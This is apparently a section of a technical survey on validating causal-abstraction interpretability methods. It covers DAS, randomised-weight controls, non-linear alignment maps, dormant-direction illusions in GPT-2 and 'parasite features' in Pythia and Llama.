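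| Randomised so far | Ordinary task score | Score after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Final classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Layer 11 as well | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Layer 10 as well | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Layer 9 as well | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Layer 8 as well | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Layer 7 as well | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

Ming reads the decline as evidence that DAS depends on what the network has learned, both in the layer where the swap is made and in the layers after it. The overall trend supports this. Small differences between rows don't mean much, since the three runs on the trained model differed by 0.08.

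The rows for layers 11 and 10 are less reassuring. These networks scored 0.333 on the ordinary task, which suggests that they give every normal input the same answer. But after the rotation was trained, swaps made them give both answers, and often the one that the algorithm predicted. The layers up to the swap were still trained, so DAS could use real information about negation and word meaning, even though that information never changed the answer on normal inputs. The partly random networks are therefore better evidence of the search's freedom than the fully random one, and DAS scored about 0.7 on them for an algorithm that they don't carry out.

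The shuffled answers test something narrower than Ming suggests. They follow no rule, so any method would score about 0.50 on new pairs. The training loss is more informative because it shows whether DAS could memorise its training pairs. It ended at 77 for the real algorithm, 680 for shuffled answers and 2,373 for random variables, so DAS apparently could not memorise the pairs in either control. DAS easily learned to produce the words "dog" and "give", which do follow a rule. A rotation of BERT's states may be too limited to fit noise but flexible enough to map a real distinction to the wrong output.

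Ming suggests testing wrong algorithms that are more plausible, and Geiger and colleagues' results already include one that scored nearly as well as their main hypothesis. The hypothesis that BERT stores only the identity of the changed word in the first sentence reached an IIA of 0.96 in the ninth layer, against 1.00 for the relation between the two words. Geiger and colleagues then found that the subspace for the relation splits almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace was therefore closer to a record of the two words than to a representation of entailment. Comparison with a random BERT could not have revealed this, because the trained network does represent the word identities and both hypotheses would have beaten the control.

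## Non-linear alignment maps and untrained networks

DAS rotates a network's state before swapping part of it, but any invertible alignment map φ can replace the rotation, as long as the researcher applies the inverse φ⁻¹ after the swap. A rotation makes sense if networks store each variable in a linear subspace, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites an exception, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

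A more flexible map could find such variables, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes meaningless if φ can be any invertible function. A perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five fairly weak assumptions. Linear maps may miss what a network has learned, and nobody has a principled rule for how much more flexibility to allow.

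### The five assumptions

- **Countable inputs.** It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
- **No collisions.** Two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer, so each state identifies its input.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, and for every possible answer, some state makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that matches the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare unit per layer.
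- **Competence.** The network already gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers meet the second assumption if their weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and nothing is rounded. Two inputs can then collide only if some random weight exactly equals one particular number, which has probability zero. Sutter and colleagues also checked 1.28 million inputs to the small trained network in their experiments, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no collisions. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, where some tokens may never be able to get the highest probability, but this seems to be rare.

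### How the proof works

We can illustrate this with the AND network from the previous section, which outputs "true" if its two hidden units add up to more than 1.8. If we number its inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and φ maps the state for input k to the point (k, k), then each coordinate alone identifies the whole input.

Suppose the hypothesised algorithm keeps x₁ in the first coordinate. The base input (0, 1) becomes (2, 2) and the source input (1, 1) becomes (4, 4), so swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 2). No input produces this point, so the researcher can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. Its coordinates also identify the source as input 4 and the base as input 2. The algorithm would take x₁ = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, and return "true". The researcher therefore sends (4, 2) to any unused state whose units sum to more than 1.8. Treating the other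 11 mixed points the same way gives an IIA of 100%.

A rival algorithm might keep x₂ in the first coordinate instead. The same swap would then combine x₂ = 1 from the source with x₁ = 0 from the base, and the answer should be "false". For this algorithm to score 100% too, the researcher only has to map (4, 2) to an unused state with a sum below 1.8. The network supplies distinct states and the ability to give both answers, and the lookup table inside φ supplies everything else.

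The full proof extends this to infinitely many inputs and to several layers. There are always enough unused states because a neural network is continuous. If a state clearly gives some answer, so do all the states close enough to it. There are uncountably many of those, and ordinary inputs and swaps use up only countably many. A penalty on unnatural states, like the one Grant and colleagues propose, wouldn't rule this out by itself, because the unused state can be arbitrarily close to a natural state that gives the required answer.

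Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. Constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and its states, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They ran experiments to test how much of the problem remains in practice.

### High scores on untrained networks

Their non-linear maps are reversible networks, which stay invertible however complicated they become. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

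a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, one computes b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). Neither F nor G has to be invertible, and adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

Sutter and colleagues first reused the task of comparing two pairs of objects, again with a multilayer perceptron with 16 units per layer. In the trained network, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the two comparisons are easiest to manipulate in the earlier layers. This pattern disappeared with a ten-layer reversible map, which scored nearly 100% in every layer of the network. In an untrained network, the most flexible map reached over 80% in the best of five runs, whereas rotations had stayed near the chance level of 50% in untrained networks of this size.

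The results for language models are more striking. The task was indirect object identification, and the hypothesised algorithm has a single yes-or-no variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B ... A gave it to" or "A and B ... B gave it to". The answer is B in the first case and A in the second. These are the results for reversible maps at the middle layer of four Pythia models:

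| Parameters | Can the trained model do the task? | IIA before training | IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million and 70 million | No | Perfect | Lower |
| 160 million and 410 million | Yes | Perfect | Near-perfect |

In a randomised-weight control, none of these trained models would have beaten its untrained version. The smaller ones would have done worse, perhaps because their states had become so similar late in training that the map could not easily separate them. It would be right to reject the evidence from this search on the basis of the control, but that wouldn't show that the 410-million-parameter model lacks the algorithm, because any result from a map this flexible would fail the control.

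The search could also fail for technical reasons. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the search's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly, so a low score on a random network may mean only that the researcher stopped the search too early. The small models also needed higher numerical precision. In one of five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the search found no map that worked well even though the model had learned the task, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that they hadn't tuned the search enough.

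### What the theorem doesn't cover

These untrained networks violate the fifth assumption because they can't do the task. No map can fix this, because without a swap φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its usual answer. If that answer is wrong, the network's output differs from the algorithm's even without an intervention, so the formal definition of an alignment isn't met.

If researchers compute IIA only on swaps, it doesn't reflect the failure. In the pair-comparison task, every example used to train the maps included a swap. The table in the AND example also doesn't require a competent network, because the researcher chooses the answer for every mixed point. The network's ordinary answers matter only when base and source are the same. The experiments therefore go beyond the theorem as stated, but the main step of its proof may still explain why they succeeded.

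A simple precaution is to report accuracy on ordinary inputs alongside IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and discards every input the network gets wrong before testing an alignment. This filter would still keep inputs that an untrained network gets right by luck, so the network should also have to reach a minimum overall accuracy.

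### Complexity against accuracy

Untrained networks show that flexible maps can succeed where there is nothing to find. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can tell two algorithms apart when the right one is known. Their task has two equivalent formulas:

(p AND q) OR (q AND r) = q AND (p OR r)

where p, q and r each say whether two objects match. An algorithm based on the left side stores "p AND q" and "q AND r", while one based on the right side stores "q" and "p OR r". They trained some networks so that swaps in the second layer followed the left-hand algorithm, and others so that swaps followed the right-hand one. They then froze the networks and searched for both algorithms in each. These are the approximate results for the second layer:

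| Algorithm built into the network | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Left-hand | Reversible network | 1.00 | Nearly 1.00 |
| Right-hand | Linear | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Right-hand | Reversible network | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while reversible networks could hardly distinguish the two algorithms. This is better evidence for restricting the map than the results from untrained networks, because both algorithms solve the task and the correct one is known. But the test favoured linear maps, because training had placed each variable in its own group of units.

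Simpler alignment maps became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned indirect object identification. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed its actual ability to do the task.

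A researcher could use this by running the randomised-weight control at several levels of complexity and reporting the level at which the gap between trained and untrained networks closes. The complexity scale would still be arbitrary, because a function that takes one layer in a reversible network might take many in another family of maps. Probing researchers had the same problem and never settled it. Some proposed plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and others counted the bits needed to describe the labels using the probe.

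### Keeping the maps linear

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear. One reason is that a network's next layer usually starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract. *Interpretability at Scale* and most later work on language models use linear maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes them in its definition of a representation, with linear maps in both directions, neither of which may lengthen a vector. This limit should make it harder to amplify a faint signal into a usable variable.

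The assumption is hard to justify without circularity. Sutter and colleagues admit that they lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear scores match Pythia's competence, but they can't turn this into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

High scores from reversible maps are also weak evidence that a network encodes variables non-linearly. In the networks trained normally on the AND–OR task, linear scores for the left-hand algorithm rose and then fell in the last two layers, while scores for reversible maps stayed near 100%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks may have moved from a linear encoding to a non-linear one, but reversible maps often scored above 80% on untrained networks for the same task.

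Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case where anyone had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some features need several linear dimensions. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence of more complex representations. It recommends more expressive maps where simple ones fail, but warns that even linear maps can find spurious pathways.

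### Testing the map on new inputs

Another response is to let the map be flexible and test whether it works beyond its training data. The main language-model experiment used new test sentences that reused names from the training data. Sutter and colleagues repeated it with different names for training and testing. On the untrained 410-million-parameter model, they could no longer find a map that worked. On the trained model, the reversible map still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well.

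A likely explanation is that the trained model already detects a repeated name, whichever name it is, so the map only has to find the result. An untrained model doesn't detect repetition, so the map has to learn what to do with particular names. The comparison is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that alignments on a random seven-billion-parameter model failed whenever the prompt changed.

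Transfer can't fully replace a limit on complexity, however. Testing on new objects of the same kind can reveal that a map has memorised its training objects, but not that it does the computation in place of the network. In the pair-comparison task, each object is a list of four random numbers, so the test objects are nearly always new. The reversible map still scored over 80% on an untrained network. It can't have memorised those objects, so it had probably learned to compare them itself, using the information that the random network preserved.

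Reversible maps had the opposite problem with the algorithm that simply stores the first object, where they scored no better than DAS, at about 50%. A reversible map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million never got above 55% on its own training data because it lacked the capacity to memorise them all.

Training made this algorithm harder to fit. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than the closest states that disagreed on at least one. The network produced almost identical states for inputs that differ only in which objects they contain, and the map had to separate those states.

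Results on new inputs are also more useful when researchers look at where an alignment fails. Li and colleagues connect two inputs in a graph if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and then look for a group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They tried this on a GPT-2 model trained to compute

answer = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃

where each part is true half the time. A linear search for the final answer in the seventh layer gave an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into two groups, according to whether "o₁ AND o₂" was true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them.

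We would expect this if the location stored only o₃. A swap would then succeed whenever o₃ is true in the source, which happens half the time. Otherwise it would succeed if the base and source agree on "o₁ AND o₂", which has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the measured value. Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. The classifiers' success suggests that the boundary is a real property of the alignment rather than an accident of the sample.

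### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. The usual response has been to tighten the definition, but Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep it loose because even a contrived map gives real control over the network's output. They conclude that a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task in this minimal sense, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

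Their example is a circuit for the pair-comparison task that stores whether the first pair matches (D₁) and the final answer (D₂). It does not separately store whether the second pair matches, but this is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. With the right translation, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. The interventions are awkward, though, because changing one comparison can mean changing both stored values. If both pairs match, D₁ and D₂ are both 1. To change only the first comparison, a researcher has to set both to 0, because the final answer must now be "false".

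Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a good explanation should predict behaviour nobody has observed yet, including on new kinds of input and after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by a general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Variables found with linear maps have helped researchers predict how language models behave on variants of a task. A map that has little to do with how the network normally works is unlikely to help with such predictions.

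They also point out that some of the maps in the theorem were too hard to learn in practice. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but Sutter and colleagues learned accurate maps for several other algorithms, including on untrained networks. The difficulty of learning the maps therefore offers only partial protection.

The two groups disagree less about experiments than about what "implements" means. Both accept that a high IIA from an unrestricted map is little evidence of what a network has learned. Using prediction as a criterion is attractive because it tests the network as well as the map. An untrained network has no competence to predict, however well the swaps succeed. But the criterion doesn't specify how much prediction is enough, or how to compare two algorithms that predict equally well.

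### Which re-codings keep an alignment intact

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from an exact alignment in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They ask which changes of coordinates are harmless, since two models may encode the same blocks with different internal coordinates. They prove that every alignment built on those blocks survives a change that applies an invertible function within each block and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates, provided the researcher updates the record of where each concept is stored. Any other change breaks at least one alignment.

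Take two concepts stored as single bits, x₁ and x₂, and re-code them as

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂

y₂ = x₂

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, which is not the same as setting y₁ to a fixed value. Reading x₁ also requires both new coordinates. The circuit that stores D₁ and D₂ has the same defect.

Some alignments survive mixing by luck. For example, if a concept is the XOR of two bits in its block, adding the same outside bit to both leaves the concept unchanged, because the two additions cancel. The theorem is about what is guaranteed for every possible alignment.

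This criterion doesn't depend on linearity. A non-linear transformation within one block meets it, while a rotation that mixes two blocks generally doesn't. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof mixes all the blocks, since each of its coordinates identifies the whole input. But researchers can't use the theorem to reject that map, because the theorem assumes the correct blocks are known, and with a real network researchers are still trying to find them.

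Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with small autoencoders that compress synthetic data into two blocks and reconstruct it. They changed one concept in a reference model and transferred the edit to separately trained models through maps fitted block by block. The normalised error of the edited outputs was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstructions. The setting was favourable because the architecture matched the process that generated the data, labelled examples identified the blocks, and the test included only the four of ten additional models that reconstructed the data well enough.

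## Spurious pathways in trained networks

Restricting an alignment map to linear functions rules out the lookup tables of the previous section, but a linear search can still make a false claim about a trained network look true by joining two learned directions that the network normally keeps separate. A random network has learned neither direction, so the same search may score much lower there. The false claim would then pass a randomised-weight control.

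### How a patch switches on a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains the simplest case with two directions in activation space. The value along the causally disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but does not affect any later layer. The value along the dormant direction would affect later layers if it changed, but it hardly changes on ordinary inputs.

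Write a state as (disconnected, dormant), and suppose the output equals the second coordinate. The base input gives (−1, 0) and the source input gives (1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. Now patch along the diagonal, whose unit vector is v = (0.71, 0.71). The source's position along v is 0.71 and the base's is −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to the base:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output is now 1, although neither input used the coordinate that produced it. Patching in the other direction gives (0, −1), so the output follows the source in both cases. A researcher who looked only at outputs would conclude that the diagonal stores the variable.

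| Patch along | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The disconnected axis | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant axis | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both axes | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The effects of patching along the two diagonals sum to zero, the effect of patching both axes, as Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula requires. A search for the largest effect keeps the diagonal that helps. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two axes works best. In this example, a patch at an angle α from the disconnected axis moves the dormant coordinate by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

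They expect such pairs of directions to be common in MLP layers. A typical MLP expands the residual state to four times its width and then projects it back. In GPT-2 small, the residual state has 768 dimensions and the hidden layer has 3,072, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the MLP's output. Suppose an earlier attention head writes a signal to the residual stream, a later head reads it, and an MLP between them has no role in passing it on. The MLP still receives the signal, so its hidden units vary with it. Its output matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one the later head reads.

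This argument is informal, but Makelov and colleagues tested part of it. Linear regressions on the hidden units of GPT-2 small recovered random directions of the residual stream with an average R² of 0.71. Classifiers also detected an added binary signal with 83% accuracy when its length was only a thousandth of that of the residual state.

### The order of names in GPT-2

The main example is indirect object identification. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use that signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but according to the original study of the circuit, its role was negligible.

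Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the hidden units of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that differed only in that order. Their main measure is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

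| Patch | Logit difference removed | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens it. Removing the ignored part of the direction also eliminates most of the effect. In ordinary runs, the MLP's output barely varies along the direction that guides the name movers, but after the patch it varies strongly.

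The direction in the residual stream does much better on the same tests. Makelov and colleagues also traced what writes to it and found that only the four signalling heads wrote different values for the two orders. Patching this direction still has a somewhat larger effect than patching the whole state, so the search has probably amplified the effect, but the excess is small compared with the MLP's.

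They also ran a partial randomised-weight control. They built an MLP with random weights, whose outputs matched the trained MLP's in size, and searched for a direction in its hidden units. They kept the trained MLP in place and added to its output the change that the patch made to the random MLP's output. The search found a direction that lowered the logit difference even more than the direction in the trained MLP had.

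Randomising the whole network would probably not have revealed this, because it would also have removed the heads that send and read the signal. Randomising only the MLP shows that the effect depends on the layer's position, not its learned weights. A claim about one component therefore needs a control that randomises only that component.

### Changing a fact in a layer that need not store it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. They used 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, covering eight kinds of fact. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP to make the model give one subject's answer for the other. Patching along this direction often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP, or only the part of the direction that affects its output, had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects'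 activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output.

This matters for model editing too. A common method changes a fact by adding a simple matrix, the product of two vectors a and b, to an MLP's output matrix W. Let u be the hidden activation for "Eiffel Tower", and suppose a patch changes the MLP's output by c. Choosing a = c and any b for which b · u = 1 gives

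(W + abᵀ)u = Wu + a(b · u) = Wu + c

Every patch along a single direction therefore has a matching edit. The edit affects every token while the patch affects only one, but in the experiments the two succeeded about equally often. Hase and colleagues (2023) had found that such edits work whether or not the edited layer appears to store the fact. Dormant directions could explain why, and they make a successful edit poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

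### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but object to calling them illusions. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

Their main objection concerns the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. They apply it to a toy network whose hidden units are (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network returns x, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the third unit carries this value. Patching that unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. But the output depends only on the combination 2h₂ + h₃, so it ignores part of the direction (0, 0, 1). The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of only 1.8. This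 is 20% of the original patch's effect, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

The 20% depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 before patching gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale and say this makes the problem worse, but a direct calculation shows the opposite.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, however. The suspect direction in this network, the diagonal between the first two units, also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the accepted direction. Because the output is a single number, removing the ignored part of each direction leaves them all on the same line, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones here. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

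The reply's broader argument doesn't depend on the toy network. A layer's natural activations vary in whatever directions its inputs and weights produce, and nothing forces these to avoid the directions that the next layer ignores. Most faithful directions will therefore have some ignored part, so finding such a part is not a sign of error. This is convincing, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP failed to move the model's preference towards the other name. If the MLP carried the signal, patching all of it would have transferred that signal, unless something else in the layer cancelled it.

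Wu and colleagues also think the evidence is weak. The direction in the MLP reversed only 4.2% of the model's preferences, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the share of logit difference removed can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half the logit difference without changing the answer.

GPT-2's preferences are much stronger than that. Its average logit difference is about 3.3, so removing 46.7% lowers the odds of the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads write and read the signal, so changing one component will seldom reverse the answer. The reply's own experiments support this point, since DAS scored 0% on each individual head in layer 8, including the two whose removal from a joint search did the most damage. A low score for one component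 therefore doesn't show that it has no role.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. The matching algorithm is "return the source's answer", and many directions could produce that for a single pair. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. The experiment on name order doesn't have this weakness, because its test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

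The two sides still disagree about what such a direction is. Wu and colleagues point out that, with the two diagonals as coordinates, the toy network computes

x − x + x

On this description, the suspect diagonal carries a real copy of x, which the other diagonal normally cancels. Linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) discuss this possibility in a longer version of their paper and find it implausible, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of signals that cancel.

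The experiment with the random MLP favours their view. That layer is untrained, so any cancelling pair in it comes from the geometry, not from anything the network learned. But the experiment doesn't settle what should count as a mechanism. Treating an MLP as a unit, and a mixture of its inner directions as suspect, assumes a particular division of the network's computation, and a description that counts the mixture as a mechanism predicts the same outputs.

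### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a wider class of errors. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. A steering direction controls some output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. A parasite feature is an alignment that uses the discriminative direction to move the network along the steering direction, although the network itself doesn't connect them. The class is wider because neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

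The paper introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model that handles English verbs correctly. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Patching along the diagonal between this neuron and the direction for grammatical number now makes the subject's gender control the verb. In practice nobody has to add the neuron, because language models already represent gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

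For an invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate has the form

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction that the swap reads and w is the direction in which it writes. With a rotation these are the same. Other linear maps require only that r · w = 1, so they can read mostly gender, write mostly to number, and amplify the signal on the way.

The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which a suitable amplification exists. Swapping between the two classes must move every state across the steering threshold, while swapping within a class must leave every state on its original side. For example:

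- The two genders are at least 2 apart along the gender direction, and subjects of the same gender are at most 0.2 apart.
- The verb is plural above 1 on the number direction and singular below −1.
- All the test sentences lie between −1.5 and −1.3 on the number direction, so their verbs are singular.

If the map multiplies differences in gender by 1.4, a swap from a masculine to a feminine subject moves the state by at least 2.8, which takes even a state at −1.5 past 1. A swap within one gender moves it by at most 0.28, which leaves even a state at −1.3 below −1. Any factor between 1.25 and 1.5 would work. The theorem holds even if the two directions are unrelated. A similar theorem covers rotations, but they can't amplify differences, so the genders would have to be more than 5 apart in this example.

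The theorem doesn't fully fit the gender example. An algorithm that ties plural verbs to feminine subjects should also give a plural verb when base and source are both feminine, but a competent English model doesn't. The experiments avoid this problem by counting a swap within one gender as correct if it changes nothing.

The experiments used Pythia-1b, with sentences such as "The man next to the counter", which should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter", which the false algorithm continues with "are". The alignment map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. The effect measure was Arora and colleagues' log odds-ratio. On held-out test sentences, swapping gender strongly shifted the verb in many layers. Rotations alone had a weaker but noticeable effect.

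The result extends beyond Pythia. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map reached an effect of 2.83 in its best layer, against 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46. An effect of 2.53 multiplies the odds of the plural verb by about 12.6, so even ordinary DAS can make gender appear to control number. The paper does not establish why the two maps did similarly well in GPT-2 medium.

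These errors can survive most of the checks in earlier sections. An untrained network has no learned direction for verb number, so a trained one would probably score much higher. Both directions are real, so the alignment also works on new sentences. The test for ignored parts can miss these errors because later layers may use gender for something else. Grant and colleagues count patches along dormant directions as divergent, but a parasite feature may put the network in a state that it also reaches naturally, such as after a plural subject.

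*Parasite Features* treats the earlier illusion as a special case of the problem it describes and calls both unfaithful. It rejects the claim about gender because English verbs don't agree with gender, so its argument avoids the dispute over ignored directions. It is less clear how to judge a case where nobody knows the right answer. The paper requires the two directions to be causally independent but doesn't define this exactly. It says it should usually be enough if the two properties are unrelated in the data, or if moving along the first direction doesn't change where the second one switches the output.

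### A plausible variable in Llama

Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so that result is unlikely to mislead anyone. The other main experiment in *Parasite Features* tests a variable that researchers had actually proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A natural hypothesis, which Mueller and colleagues included in their benchmark, is that the model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and separately stores whether to carry a one.

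The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model stores the carry as a variable, swapping in its value from the second sum should change the answer to the first from 91 to 81. Rotations can't produce an alignment that does this reliably. The slightly more flexible map succeeded on held-out sums and worked best in layer 20.

Three further tests in the paper are evidence against the usual interpretation of this result, which is that the model has a carry variable and rotations are too limited to find it.

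### Tests for necessity

The first test removes the two-dimensional subspace that the map found, and then lets the model finish the sum.

| Removed from layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The subspace found by the search | 98.8% |
| A random two-dimensional subspace, average of ten | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

With random digits, 45% of sums need a carry, so losing the only record of the carry should cause far more errors than this. Intervening on the subspace is enough to control the answer, but the model's addition hardly depends on it. The 0.3-point loss is still more than twice the reported margin for random subspaces, so the subspace may contribute slightly to addition.

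The paper adds that self-repair could hide a larger role, so it treats the small drop as strong evidence, but not proof, that the subspace is unused. The test also requires a task that the model can do. It doesn't apply to the claim about gender, because there is no correct behaviour to damage.

### Deliberately false hypotheses

Another check is to repeat the search, this time for an algorithm that the network certainly doesn't use. In real addition, a carry changes the answer by 10. *Parasite Features* trained the same kind of map to make a carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, using the same model, layer and set-up. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

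No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the ones digits overflow. If a search can find a "variable" that adds 7, then finding one that adds 10 is very weak evidence for the proposed algorithm. The real hypothesis could beat even the least successful false one by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A test on sentiment gave a similar result. Llama classified sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The adjectives should determine the answer, but the search made it depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. On test sentences with all new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic increased the probability of the target answer relative to the other answer by a factor of about 37.

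Arora and colleagues' control task, in which the search has to produce "dog" or "give", works on a similar principle. A false hypothesis can be a closer comparison than the control task because its outputs are ordinary answers to the original task. As in a randomised-weight control, the search should be the same for the false hypothesis as for the one being tested.

The original hypothesis may be true even if false ones also succeed. A map could find the model's real carry variable and connect it to a direction that adds 7. *Parasite Features* accepts that Llama may still represent the carry somewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

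### Maps of the subspace

The remaining test shows more directly whether the alignment has joined two separate directions. The researchers repeatedly picked a random test prompt, moved the model's state to a point in the two-dimensional subspace, and recorded how the output changed, covering points all over the subspace. They then marked where the unaltered prompts lay.

For subject-verb agreement, a real rule of English grammar, the map was as expected. Prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separates the two groups of prompts also changes the output.

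For gender and for the carry, the prompts formed two clear groups, but both groups lay in a region where the output didn't change. The regions where it did change, by plus or minus 10 for the carry, lay along the diagonal at right angles to the line between the groups. Ordinary sums with and without a carry differ in a direction that doesn't have this effect, and only the alignment map turns that difference into a change in the answer.

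Such a map is easy to read because the subspace has only two dimensions. Many alignments use far more, so a researcher would have to choose which slices to examine. Researchers can avoid this limit by tracing what writes to the subspace and what reads from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the order of names, but they need to know much of the circuit already.

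## Circuits found in random networks

A circuit search looks for the subset of a network's components that produces a behaviour, such as choosing the right name in indirect object identification. With enough components to choose from, it can find a subset that does the task even if the weights are random. Alignment searches, which look for one variable in a layer, have a similar weakness.

### How a search finds and scores a circuit

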